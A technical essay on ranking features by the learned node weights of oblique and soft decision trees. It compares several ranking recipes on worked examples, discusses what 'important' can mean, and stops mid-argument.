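# Ranking features by the learned node weights of a tree classifier: methods, pitfalls and tests

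## Decision trees whose nodes weigh many features at once

A decision tree classifies an input by passing it through a sequence of tests. Each internal node holds a test that sends the input towards one of two branches, and the sequence ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. In the best-known kind of tree, each test uses a single feature, such as a patient's age. Other trees combine many features in each test by multiplying each feature by a learned number, the node weight, and adding up the products. Researchers often rank features by the size of these weights. They take the top-ranked features to be the ones that matter most to the classifier, and sometimes treat the ranking as an account of how the classifier reaches its decisions. How useful such a ranking is depends first on how these trees make predictions.

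### From one feature to a weighted sum

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, uses credit applications to illustrate a decision tree that tests one feature per node. The root node rejects applicants who already have a loan with the bank. The next node rejects those with an account balance below 10,354.5, and the last approves the remaining applicants who are older than 26.5 years. A decision is easy to explain by listing the tests along its path, because only the features in those tests played a part. If an applicant is rejected at the root, for example, neither balance nor age affected the decision.

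The price is a certain clumsiness. Each test cuts the space of possible inputs parallel to one of its axes, so if the real boundary runs diagonally (a younger applicant needs a higher balance, say), the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of small cuts. An oblique tree avoids the staircase by testing a weighted sum. At each internal node an input goes right if

w·x + b > 0

and left otherwise. Here x is the list of feature values, w the list of node weights, one per feature, and b a constant called the bias, which sets the threshold. The expression w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all the features. With two features the boundary is a straight line at any angle, and with more it is the flat equivalent, a hyperplane. As Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, point out, the ordinary tree is the special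 case in which only one weight at each node differs from zero.

Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994), in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, found that oblique trees are often much smaller than single-feature trees. But each node is harder to read. Marton notes that people struggle with explanations that involve more than three dimensions at once, and a node's sum can easily have dozens of terms. The obvious way to simplify this is to look only at the few largest weights.

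### Soft nodes and path probabilities

Suppose a node has a weight of 0.8 on balance, 0.6 on age and a bias of −0.5, with both features on a scale where 0 is the average. An applicant with a balance of 1.0 and an age of 0.5 gets 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6 and goes right, as would applicants with sums of 0.01 and 10. A soft decision tree also takes the size of the sum into account. In *Soft Decision Trees*, İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın (2012) send every input down both branches, each with a probability that depends on the sum. The gate, which is the function that turns the sum into a probability, is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The applicant above goes right with a probability of σ(0.6), about 0.65, and left with a probability of about 0.35.

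Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, added a factor β, the inverse temperature, to keep the gates from being too soft:

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

With β = 5, the same applicant goes right with a probability of 0.95. The larger β is, the closer the gate comes to a hard test. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the weights and the bias. Conventions vary between papers, which matters when comparing their weights. Moayyedi and Yang divide by a temperature T, where Frosst and Hinton multiply by β. In the formulas of İrsoy and colleagues, the gate gives the probability of the left branch, so a positive weight pushes an input left instead of right, though the size of the weight means the same thing.

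The path probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it from the root. Each leaf holds a leaf distribution, a fixed set of class probabilities that the tree learns in training. Frosst and Hinton nicknamed the leaves "bigots" because these distributions do not depend on the input. Features in such a tree therefore influence the prediction only through the gates, which is one reason the node weights attract so much attention.

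The same applicant now passes through an invented tree with two levels of internal nodes. The root assigns 0.65 to its right branch. The root's right child assigns 0.3 to its own right branch, and the left child assigns 0.96 to its right branch.

| Route from the root | Path probability | Probability of approval at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.35 × 0.04 = 0.014 | 0.30 |
| left, right | 0.35 × 0.96 = 0.336 | 0.10 |
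| right, left | 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455 | 0.60 |
| right, right | 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.195 | 0.20 |

### Two ways to get a prediction

Frosst and Hinton describe two rules for turning these numbers into an answer. The first uses only the distribution of the leaf with the greatest path probability. For the applicant, that is the third leaf, which gives approval a probability of 0.60. The second averages the distributions of all the leaves, weighted by path probability, and gives 0.35. The same tree therefore approves the applicant under the first rule and refuses them under the second. Another variant, from Yang's *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026), averages the leaves' raw scores before converting them to probabilities, which gives 0.30 in this example.

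Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over the leaves was marginally more accurate, but they chose to predict from a single leaf because the prediction is easier to explain. In a tree with eight levels of internal nodes, an averaged prediction depends on all 255 nodes, while the path to one leaf passes through eight. Marton adds that using a single leaf makes individual decisions easier to follow but leaves the tree as a whole as hard to understand as before.

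The eight nodes on the path do not fully explain even a single decision. Whether a leaf has the greatest path probability also depends on the other leaves' probabilities, and so on gates outside its path. If the right-hand node in the example had been undecided, at 0.5 each way, its two leaves would have had 0.325 each. The "left, right" leaf would then have had the greatest probability, 0.336, although the root gate still favours the right.

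How much this matters depends on how steep the gates are. Moayyedi and Yang trained soft trees on artificial data with two features and four classes. They then "froze" the trees by keeping every weight, replacing each gate with the corresponding hard test and giving each leaf its most likely class. At a temperature of 1, freezing lowered test accuracy from 90.35% to 83.10%. When they gradually lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training, the soft tree reached 91.85% and the frozen one 91.80%. One can fairly speak of the path that an input takes through a tree trained with the gradually lowered temperature. But a reader who interprets the weights of a tree trained at a temperature of 1 as hard tests is picturing a noticeably different classifier from the one that made the predictions.

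### How the weights come about

A tiny change to a weight in a hard test usually leaves every training example on the same branch, so the error stays the same and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Traditional algorithms therefore choose the tests one at a time, from the root down. A gate's output changes smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can calculate how a small change to each weight, bias and leaf parameter in the tree would affect the error on a batch of examples, then adjust them all slightly to reduce it. The slope of a gate with respect to the weight on feature j is β·p(1 − p)·xⱼ, so an example affects a node's weights most when the gate is near 0.5, and hardly at all when it is close to 0 or 1. İrsoy and colleagues still grew their trees node by node and used gradient descent only for the newest split. Frosst and Hinton fixed the size of the tree in advance and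 updated all the parameters simultaneously. Because this method learns the weights at all the nodes together, an individual node's test may not make sense on its own.

Frosst and Hinton also needed a penalty, because without it some nodes sent almost every example to the same side, where the gate is flat and learning stalls. The penalty pushes each node to divide its examples evenly between its two branches. It is strongest at the root and halves with each level below. The weights near the top are therefore trained both to predict the class and to split the data evenly.

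### Where the reading of node weights comes from

Frosst and Hinton wanted a model whose individual decisions a person could follow, without giving up too much of a neural network's accuracy. They used distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. They first trained a network, the teacher, on labelled examples, then trained the tree on targets that blended the true labels with the teacher's predicted probabilities. These targets carry more information than the labels alone. For example, the target for a sloppily written 3 may include a sizeable probability for 8, and the tree can learn from that. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45% test accuracy, and the network reached 99.21%. The distilled tree reached 96.76%, about halfway between. The tree imitates the teacher's outputs but,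 by Frosst and Hinton's account, works in a completely different way, so its ability to imitate the teacher does not establish that it explains the teacher.

Those figures date from 2017, and soft gates are no longer the only way to reach them. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) rewrites a hard oblique tree as an equivalent neural network and trains that network by ordinary gradient descent, without a teacher. At the same depth of 8, the resulting trees average 96.16% on MNIST.

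The images of node weights in the 2017 paper were the part that caught on. A node in an MNIST tree has one weight per pixel, so Frosst and Hinton could display each node's weights as an image the size of the input. They called these images filters and proposed explaining a prediction by the filters along the path to the chosen leaf, together with the branch taken at each. Their main example is the rightmost internal node of a tree of depth 4, where the only remaining digits are 3 and 8. They read its filter as a detector for ink in the two places that would join the ends of a 3 and make it an 8. This reading is attractive because only one contrast remains at that node and anybody can see whether the image fits it. However, a viewer who already knows that the node separates 3s from 8s also knows where in the image to look.

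Frosst and Hinton's second reading is of a tree trained on Connect4, a game in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The dataset pairs board positions with the eventual result. A distilled tree of depth 8 predicted the result with 80.60% accuracy, against 78.63% without distillation. (Panda and colleagues now report 82.03% for a hard tree.) From the root's filter, Frosst and Hinton concluded that the game has two distinct types, one with pieces at the edges of the board and one with pieces in the centre, and that these unfold so differently that it helped the tree to separate them first. This goes further than their first reading by making a claim about Connect4 itself, based on one picture of one tree's weights. The penalty for uneven splits is also strongest at the root, so the tree may have separated edge from centre partly because doing so divides the positions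 into halves. Frosst and Hinton report no experiment, for this reading or the one about 3 and 8, that changes the relevant pixels or squares to test whether the predictions change too.

They concentrated on spatial data so that the filters could be visualised. For a third dataset, in which numerical attributes describe printed letters, they report accuracies but don't interpret the filters. Others soon began interpreting node weights for data that aren't images. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distils a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a soft tree of depth 3. The inputs are the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and velocity of the pole, and a row of four coloured squares at each node shows their weights. The paper concludes from these squares that the decision at the root "depends most heavily on the pole angle".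 A reader can take in the whole row when there are only four features. A tree with only three internal nodes, each testing a single feature, also earned the maximum score on the task, and its tests can be read without interpreting weights.

Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, follows Frosst and Hinton's design in a software package and applies it to clinical data. The main figure shows a tree trained on the records of heart-failure patients. Each internal node lists only the features with the largest weights there, along with the split probabilities. According to the caption, this can give insight into feature importance and the classifier's reasoning. Because the figure lists features separately for each node, a single ranking for the whole tree would need a formula for combining the nodes.

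Shamir measures accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over seven clinical datasets, the soft tree averaged 0.87, which is better than a single ordinary tree (0.83) and about level with logistic regression (0.88), random forests (0.89) and the boosted-tree method XGBoost (0.87). On the heart-failure data it scored 0.86, against 0.92 for random forests. These results support using the soft tree as a classifier, but they don't show whether the features printed at its nodes are the important ones, and Shamir does not test that. Shamir also ran simulations with up to 500 features, of which exactly 30 contributed to the outcome, and could have checked whether the largest weights fell on those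 30, but the paper reports only the AUC.

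## How a feature ranking is computed from node weights

A soft tree with 255 internal nodes has 255 lists of weights, but a ranking has only one number per feature, so the lists have to be combined. Some methods summarise a single node, some use the nodes along one input's path, and others use the whole tree. Different methods can rank the features of the same tree in opposite orders.

An invented tree, small enough to check by hand, shows how this happens. It has two levels of internal nodes and three standardised features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every bias is 0 and β is 1. The data are symmetric about zero, so every input has an equally common mirror image with all its signs reversed.

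| Internal node | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Weight on feature 3 | Fraction of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left child | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Right child | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The halves in the last column follow from the symmetry. An input with a weighted sum of 1.5 at the root goes right with probability 0.82, and its mirror image, with a sum of −1.5, goes right with probability 0.18. Each pair averages 0.5, so each child receives half of the total probability. A hard test at the root would also divide the inputs in half.

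### The largest weights at each node

The simplest method uses only the weights at one node, sorting them by absolute value and keeping the top k. Shamir's figure of the heart-failure tree presents its nodes this way. With k = 1, the example yields feature 1 at the root, feature 3 at the left child and feature 2 at the right child. Each feature comes first once, so these lists don't give an overall ranking. One could count how often each feature appears in the lists, but the count depends on k. With k = 2, feature 2 appears three times, feature 1 twice and feature 3 only once, although feature 3 has the largest weight in the tree.

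A top-k list also gives no idea of how large the lead is. Yang measures this with the weight share, which is a feature's absolute weight divided by the sum of the absolute weights at the same node:

ρⱼ = |wⱼ| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where d is the number of features. Yang then reports the largest share, its margin over the second largest, and k90, the number of top features that together hold 90% of the weight. At the root of the example the shares are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the margin is 0.33 and k90 is 2. At the left child, feature 3 has a share of 0.91 and k90 is 1.

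Real nodes can be much less clear-cut. Yang trained ordinary soft trees on 64-pixel images of digits. On average, the top pixel at a node held 0.038 of the weight, only 0.002 more than the next pixel. In a tree trained to play a small version of Pac-Man from 14 features, ten features were needed at an average node to reach 90% of the weight.

The signs of the weights can lead a method to pick the wrong feature even at a single node. Moattari (2026), in *Interpretable Multimodal Classification with Linear Discriminant Tree Ensembles*, records the m features with the highest values and the m with the lowest at each node. Where a node has weights of both signs, this finds the strongest feature in each direction. But at the right child of the example, with m = 1, the lowest value belongs to feature 3, which has a weight of 0 and so plays no part there. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020),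 in *CDT*, describe discretisation, which replaces a soft node with a hard test on its top feature. Their formula selects the largest weight without taking absolute values, so as printed it would select a weight of 0.1 over one of −5.

### The path of one input

Ding and colleagues also combine the weights of several nodes. They trained soft trees to imitate programs that play simple control games, such as landing a spacecraft, and wanted to see which measurements counted in each decision. Their explanation I adds up the weights of the nodes on an input's path:

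I(x) = Σ wₙ, over the nodes n on the path of x

In the example tree, the input (1, −0.5, 2) has a sum of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 at the root, so it goes right with probability 0.82. At the right child the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it goes left with probability 0.62. Explanation I is therefore (2, 1, 0) + (1, 3, 0) = (3, 4, 0). Feature 2 ranks first, and feature 3 scores 0 despite its unusually high value because the only node that uses it is not on the path. That score makes sense if the tree predicts from a single leaf. If the tree averages over all its leaves, explanation I leaves out the 18% of the input's path probability that passes through the left child.

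Feature values affect explanation I only by determining the path. Every input that passes through the right child gets (3, 4, 0), and every one that passes through the left child gets (2, 1.5, 5), so this tree can produce only two explanations.

Explanation II multiplies each node's weights by a branch probability, which Ding and colleagues treat as the node's confidence. They reason that an input close to a node's boundary could easily have landed on the other side, so that node's weights should count less. If we use the probability of the branch taken at each node, the example gives 0.82 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.62 × (1, 3, 0) = (2.26, 2.68, 0).

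The printed formula differs slightly from this reasoning. It pairs a node's weights with the probability of arriving at the node from its parent, not with the probability of the branch that the input takes next. The root has no parent, so if its factor is 1, the result is (2, 1, 0) + 0.82 × (1, 3, 0) = (2.82, 3.45, 0). The order of the features is the same here, but anyone who wants to reproduce the method has to choose. The choice may matter little in practice. On a path that always takes the likelier branch, the factor lies between 0.5 and 1, so it can at most halve a node's contribution. Ding and colleagues report that most of these probabilities were close to 1 in their trees, which makes explanation II almost identical to explanation I. (Their explanation III is the gradient of the tree's output, which depends on the leaves as well as the weights.)

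A more serious problem is that both sums keep the signs of the weights. These signs depend on which branch is on the right. Suppose we swap the two leaves below the right child and reverse the signs of its weights, giving (−1, −3, 0). Every input still reaches the same class probabilities with the same path probability, so the tree's predictions don't change. But explanation I for the input above changes from (3, 4, 0) to (1, −2, 0). Taking absolute values before adding removes this ambiguity. It also discards the direction in which each feature pushes the input, which isn't needed to rank features by size.

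To summarise the whole tree, Ding and colleagues average the explanations over all the steps of one or more plays of the game. In the example, if each input takes the likelier branch at the root, half the inputs get (3, 4, 0) and half get (2, 1.5, 5). The average is (2.5, 2.75, 2.5), so feature 2 ranks narrowly first. Multiplying each node's weights by the fraction of the data that reaches it and adding the results gives the same average. Ding and colleagues instead choose the path with the greatest overall probability, which can shift these proportions a little. The left child has a steep gate that gives nearly all of its probability to one leaf, so the most probable path can go left even when the root gives the right branch a slightly higher probability.

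An average like this describes the tree on the inputs used to compute it. In a game, the player's moves determine which situations come next, so two trees may be averaged over different situations even if both start from the same position. Ding and colleagues therefore also compared their trees on one fixed set of recorded situations.

### Totals for the whole tree

The most direct way to cover the whole tree is to add up the absolute weights at all the nodes, which requires no data:

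Sⱼ = Σ |wₙⱼ|, over all internal nodes n

In the example, feature 1 scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, feature 2 scores 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5 and feature 3 scores 0 + 5 + 0 = 5, so feature 3 ranks first and feature 1 last. This total counts the root no more heavily than a node that only a handful of inputs reach. In a full tree, the lowest level of internal nodes contains more nodes than all the levels above it combined, so most of the terms come from nodes that each handle a small part of the data.

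Stepišnik and Kocev (2020), in *Oblique Predictive Clustering Trees*, avoid this by taking the amount of data into account. Their trees use hard oblique tests, and they score the features of a tree with

imp = Σ (Nₙ/N) · wₙ/‖wₙ‖₁, over all internal nodes n

where Nₙ is the number of training examples that reach node n, N is the total number, and ‖wₙ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights at the node. Each node gets a budget equal to its fraction of the data, and the formula divides that budget among the features in proportion to their weights. For an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many trees, Stepišnik and Kocev average the scores over the trees.

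As printed, the formula takes absolute values in the denominator but not in the numerator, so negative weights lower a feature's score. The scores would then depend on the arbitrary choice of which branch is on the right. In the altered example, which reverses the signs at the right child but makes identical predictions, feature 2 would score 0.333 + 0.045 − 0.375, or about 0.004, compared with 0.75 in the original tree. The signs in Stepišnik and Kocev's own trees are often arbitrary too, because one of their two training methods starts each node from random weights and the other first sorts the examples into two clusters, either of which can count as positive. A feature that many trees use could therefore lose much of its score when its positive and negative weights cancel. With absolute values in the numerator as well, the fraction becomes the weight share, and the calculation for the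 example is as follows.

| Node | Fraction × weight shares | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 × (0.667, 0.333, 0) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Left child | 0.5 × (0, 0.091, 0.909) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| Right child | 0.5 × (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Feature 1 now ranks first and feature 3 last, the reverse of the ranking by summed absolute weights. The three scores add up to 2 because every input passes through two internal nodes. The same method works for a soft tree if each node's average path probability replaces the fraction of examples that reach it. In the example, both are 0.5.

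Stepišnik and Kocev tested their scores by adding one random feature for every real feature in a dataset, then training ensembles on the enlarged data. On the six datasets they show, the random features did not get high scores. This is some evidence that the method doesn't rank noise highly, but it doesn't test whether the real features are in the right order. They report in *Semi-supervised oblique predictive clustering trees* (2021) that trees that also learn from unlabelled examples give more meaningful scores when labels are scarce.

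### Why the two rankings disagree

One ranking uses raw weights. The other replaces them with weight shares and multiplies by the fraction of the data. Making each change separately gives two more rankings.

| Recipe | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | Feature 3 |
| Absolute weights × fraction of data | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 | Feature 2 |
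| Weight shares | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.91 | Feature 2 |
| Weight shares × fraction of data | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Feature 1 |

Any of the three features can therefore come first. (Multiplying each weight by its feature's spread would not settle the matter, because every feature here has a standard deviation of 1.)

There is a good argument for using weight shares when the tests are hard. Multiplying a node's weights and bias by 10 doesn't change a hard test, so the overall size of the weights is meaningless. Yet it affects a ranking by absolute weights. If a feature has the largest absolute weight at some node, scaling up that node enough puts the feature first. Weight shares stay the same when a node is rescaled.

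In a soft tree, the overall size of a node's weights matters because larger weights make the gate steeper. A node with weights (0.02, 0.01, 0) has the same weight shares as the root of the example. But it sends an input with values of 1 for features 1 and 2 to the right with a probability of only 0.507, compared with 0.95 at the root. Weight shares give this node full credit even though it hardly separates its inputs. Yang guards against the extreme case by separately counting nodes whose absolute weights add up to no more than 10⁻⁸, and found none in the trees for classification. A node with weights of 0.02 and 0.01 would pass that check. Multiplying raw weights by the fraction of the data that reaches the node avoids this problem, and it also keeps raw weights from exaggerating nodes that few inputs reach. However, doubling a node's weights still doubles its contribution under this method,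 even when the gate is already close to 0 or 1 for nearly every input and the change scarcely affects where the inputs go.

Weighting each node by the fraction of the data that reaches it also makes the ranking depend on the population. If 60% of a new dataset goes right at the root of the example tree, feature 1 scores 0.667 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.817, and feature 2 scores 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.091 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.820. Feature 2 now ranks above feature 1, although the weights in the tree are unchanged.

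### Adding the quality of the split

A node can split many samples but do little to separate the classes. The usual importance score for trees with one feature per node therefore also depends on how much each split reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are. The software documentation in NeuroData's *Oblique Random Forests* applies this approach to oblique trees, combining the fraction of the samples with the decrease in impurity and scaling the scores to add up to 1. According to the documentation, these scores come from the training data, so they may not reflect what helps on new data, and they favour features with many distinct values.

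When a node splits on a single feature, that feature gets all the credit for the split. A node in an oblique tree splits on a weighted sum of features, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them. *Learning ON Large Datasets Using Bit-String Trees* (2025) describes a classifier with oblique splits and concludes that directly estimating each feature's contribution to a split is not feasible. It instead uses a perturbation test, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of performance. Other methods use the node weights to divide the credit.

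Moattari does so for classifiers that recognise emotions from text, sound and video. Each node's weights come from linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sum that best separates the averages of two classes relative to the spread within them. To obtain a score for the whole tree, Moattari first gives each node j a value:

G′ⱼ = Gⱼ · Nⱼ · (positives sent right − positives sent left) / (examples sent the correct way)

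Here Gⱼ is the information gain, a common measure of how well a split separates the classes, and Nⱼ is the number of examples at the node. Positives are examples of the class of interest, such as happy utterances. The correct way is right for positives and left for all other examples. A feature's score is the average of its contributions at the nodes, weighted by G′ⱼ. Moattari uses this weighting to keep nodes that mostly reject negatives from dominating the ranking.

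This formula can give a useful split a value of 0. Suppose a node receives 40 positives and 60 negatives, and sends 20 positives right and everything else left. The right branch is pure, but the node's value is 0 because the positives are evenly divided. The formula also requires the right branch to represent the positive class, which linear discriminant analysis can ensure. In a soft tree trained by gradient descent, the two branches have no fixed meaning, and swapping them would reverse the value's sign.

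Moattari found that the resulting word rankings agreed with human labels of happy and sad words more often than ordinary importance scores did. This is evidence that the rankings look sensible to people, but a classifier may rely on words that don't look sensible, and a ranking that placed those words low would score well on this test.

### Counting significant coefficients

Menze, Kelm and colleagues (2011), in *On Oblique Random Forests*, do not add up weights at all. A random forest is an ensemble in which each tree sees a random sample of the examples and each node a random selection of the features. Menze and colleagues fit a linear model at each node to find the weights. For every split they then calculate an analysis of variance, a statistical test of how much each feature contributes to the fitted model. A feature's score is the number of splits in which its contribution is significant:

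score of feature j = number of splits where pⱼ ≤ 0.01

The p-value pⱼ is the probability of seeing a contribution at least that large if the feature contributed nothing. The recipe requires the training examples at every node as well as the weights, and the sign of a weight doesn't affect the result. Unlike in the other recipes, a large weight may not count if the examples at its node determine it imprecisely, while a small weight may count if they determine it precisely. Nodes near the root have more examples, so weaker contributions can be significant there. The recipe therefore tends to favour those nodes, even though every significant result adds just 1. The count leaves out the size of the contribution, so a feature that barely passes the threshold gets the same credit as one that determines the split almost alone.

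The count needs many splits to be informative. For one set of infrared spectra of blood serum, Menze and colleagues used 9,000 oblique trees, compared with 1,500 ordinary ones for the standard importance score. They used more because oblique trees have fewer splits, so a larger forest is needed to sample all the features. The method also can't be applied unchanged to a single soft tree. Its p-values come from models fitted separately at each node, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the nodes of a soft tree together. An ordinary analysis of variance at one node would ignore this and could give misleading p-values.

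This method has more than one version. *Multiparametric MRI-based differentiation of WHO grade II/III glioma and WHO grade IV glioblastoma* (2016), a study of brain tumours, used obliqueRF, the software package for these forests. It describes a score that rises by 1 when a feature is significant at the 0.05 level and falls by 1 when it is not. Suppose one feature was available at 100 splits and significant at 40 of them, and another was available at 60 and significant at 35. A plain count of significant splits ranks the first feature higher, 40 to 35. The version with subtraction gives −20 and +10, which ranks the second higher. The two versions produce the same ranking if they use the same threshold and all features are available equally often. Random selection makes availability roughly equal in a very large forest; the tumour study used 300 trees. Reproducing either score now takes some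 extra work, because the software archive CRAN removed the package from its active collection in May 2022.

### Naming the recipe

The obliqueRF example shows that a method's name may not be enough to tell how a ranking was computed. A reader needs to know whether the calculation used absolute values, whether it divided the weights by their sum at each node, how it weighted the nodes, and which data determined the node weightings. If the features are ranked for a single input, the reader also needs to know how the path was defined.

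*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) used trees with one feature per node to imitate the judgements of individual examiners. It scored each split by multiplying the fraction of cases at the node by 1/(depth + 1), where the root has a depth of 0. The paper calls this "one plausible operationalization rather than a unique or validated measure". Applying this weighting to the weight shares in the example gives scores of 0.73, 0.54 and 0.23. The order is the same as without the depth factor, but feature 1's lead over feature 2 grows from 0.04 to 0.19.

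Nothing in the example tree makes any one of these results the definitive weight-based ranking. The claim "Feature 1 is the most important according to the node weights" therefore can't be checked until someone specifies how the ranking was computed. Anyone with the tree and the data can check a claim that includes the method, such as "Feature 1 has the highest weight share, weighted by the fraction of training data at each node".

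## What "important" can mean, and the argument from weights to reasoning

Once the method is fixed, "feature 1 ranks first" only reports the result of a calculation, but people usually infer more from it. A doctor who sees blood pressure at the top of a ranking may conclude that the classifier would give a different answer if the patient's reading were lower, that it would make more mistakes without the reading, that high blood pressure is a sign of the disease, or even that lowering blood pressure would help. These are different claims, and none of them follows from the weights alone.

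| Meaning of "important" | Test |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | Look up whether the feature has a large weight in a node's formula. |
| Sensitivity | Change the feature's value, keep the other inputs fixed, and see whether the tree's output changes. |
| Reliance | Disturb the feature's values across a dataset, keep the tree fixed, and see how far its accuracy falls. |
| Association | Ignore the tree and check in the data whether the feature carries information about the class. |
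| Cause | Change the feature in the world and see whether the outcome changes. |

### How the meanings come apart

A feature with a large coefficient can affect the output less than one with a small coefficient if its range is narrower. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the example of a linear formula that predicts a score from mood and preparation time. One step in mood adds 5% to the score, and one unit of preparation time adds 1.5%. But preparation time ranges from 0 to 50, so it can shift the score by up to 75%, three times as much as mood can.

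A tree can also be sensitive to a feature without relying on it. If changing the feature raises the probability of approval from 0.7 to 0.9, the output changes but the decision and the accuracy do not. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure reliance as the model's expected loss after swapping the feature's values between examples, divided by its ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. They use the word "reliance" instead of "importance" to make clear that they are describing how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature.

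A model can rely on a feature that has no association with the class. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show this in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* with two fair coins and a class that is 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the class, but a tree that tests the first coin at the root and the second at both children is always right. Shuffling either coin's values makes half the tree's predictions wrong, so the tree relies heavily on both. Conversely, a noisy copy of an informative feature is associated with the class, but a model that already has the original can ignore the copy.

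Association does not establish cause. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment.

### The case for reading the weights

The best argument for reading node weights is that the tree computes with them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, opposes explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one, because the second model can reproduce the first one's predictions using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But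 age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may have used only those. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, because they provide explanations faithful to what they compute.

A tree and its own weights cannot diverge in this way. Yang argues for keeping a soft tree instead of converting it into simpler rules for the same reason, because the tree that the reader inspects is the one that makes the predictions. Reading the weights can also settle some questions without an experiment. For example, if a feature has a weight of exactly 0 at every node, changing its value cannot change the output.

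However, the argument applies to the whole tree, including its signs, biases and leaf distributions, most of which a ranking leaves out. Rudin criticises heat maps of images on similar grounds, because they show which parts of an image matter to a network but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A ranking of a credit tree's features has this problem too, because the same list has to explain both approvals and refusals. Rudin's objection to second models also applies to a distilled tree if someone uses it to explain its teacher.

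### Does importance require association?

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) argue that people who hear that a feature is important normally assume it has something to do with the outcome. They therefore require that a feature be called important only if it is associated with the class. Association alone is not sufficient, since a model may not use every associated feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement to ranking methods and conclude that the weights of even simple linear models fail it. For instance, a model that predicts a disease from blood pressure and age may put a large weight on age only to correct blood pressure for its normal variation with age, although age has no association with the disease.

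They argue from what people want importance scores for, such as checking a model for faults, discovering new relationships or choosing where to intervene. Suppose a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex. The model may be exploiting an association between sex and job performance in its training data, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score, so that the output no longer varies with sex. A regulator would judge these two models very differently but could not tell them apart from the weight alone. A drop in accuracy would not distinguish them either. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated that a linear classifier's error also rises when one shuffles such a correcting feature or sets its weight to zero.

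The main reply is that describing a model serves a different purpose from describing the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. One version credits only features that the model uses. In a linear model, each feature's credit is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The other version also credits correlated features, including ones that were never given to the model. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index, this version still gave body mass index some of the credit.

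They then tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants replaced their top-ranked features with average values, one at a time. Their predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from the version that is true to the model. In the second, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the version that is true to the data found more of the 40. The loan result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly the credit that the true-to-the-model version assigns. It still illustrates that an applicant who wants a different answer from the bank's model needs to know which features that model uses, whether or not they are related to repayment.

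Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful, for example in debugging. Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to find every feature a model uses so that they can remove the rest. A list that omitted the correcting features would lead these developers to delete inputs the model needs.

The requirement is also too strict as a definition of importance for trees, which are designed to combine features across levels. Neither coin in the earlier example is associated with the class on its own, so a tree that uses both to predict the class perfectly would have no important features. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in non-linear settings the information may lie in the dependencies between features, and leave a better definition to future work. The requirement is still a good rule for wording. Someone who publishes a weight-based ranking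 can say that it describes what is in the tree's formulas, but should check a feature's association with the disease separately before calling it a sign of the disease.

### From the largest weight to the model's reason

Calling the top-ranked features the classifier's reasons is a bolder claim than any in the table. The argument for it has five premises:

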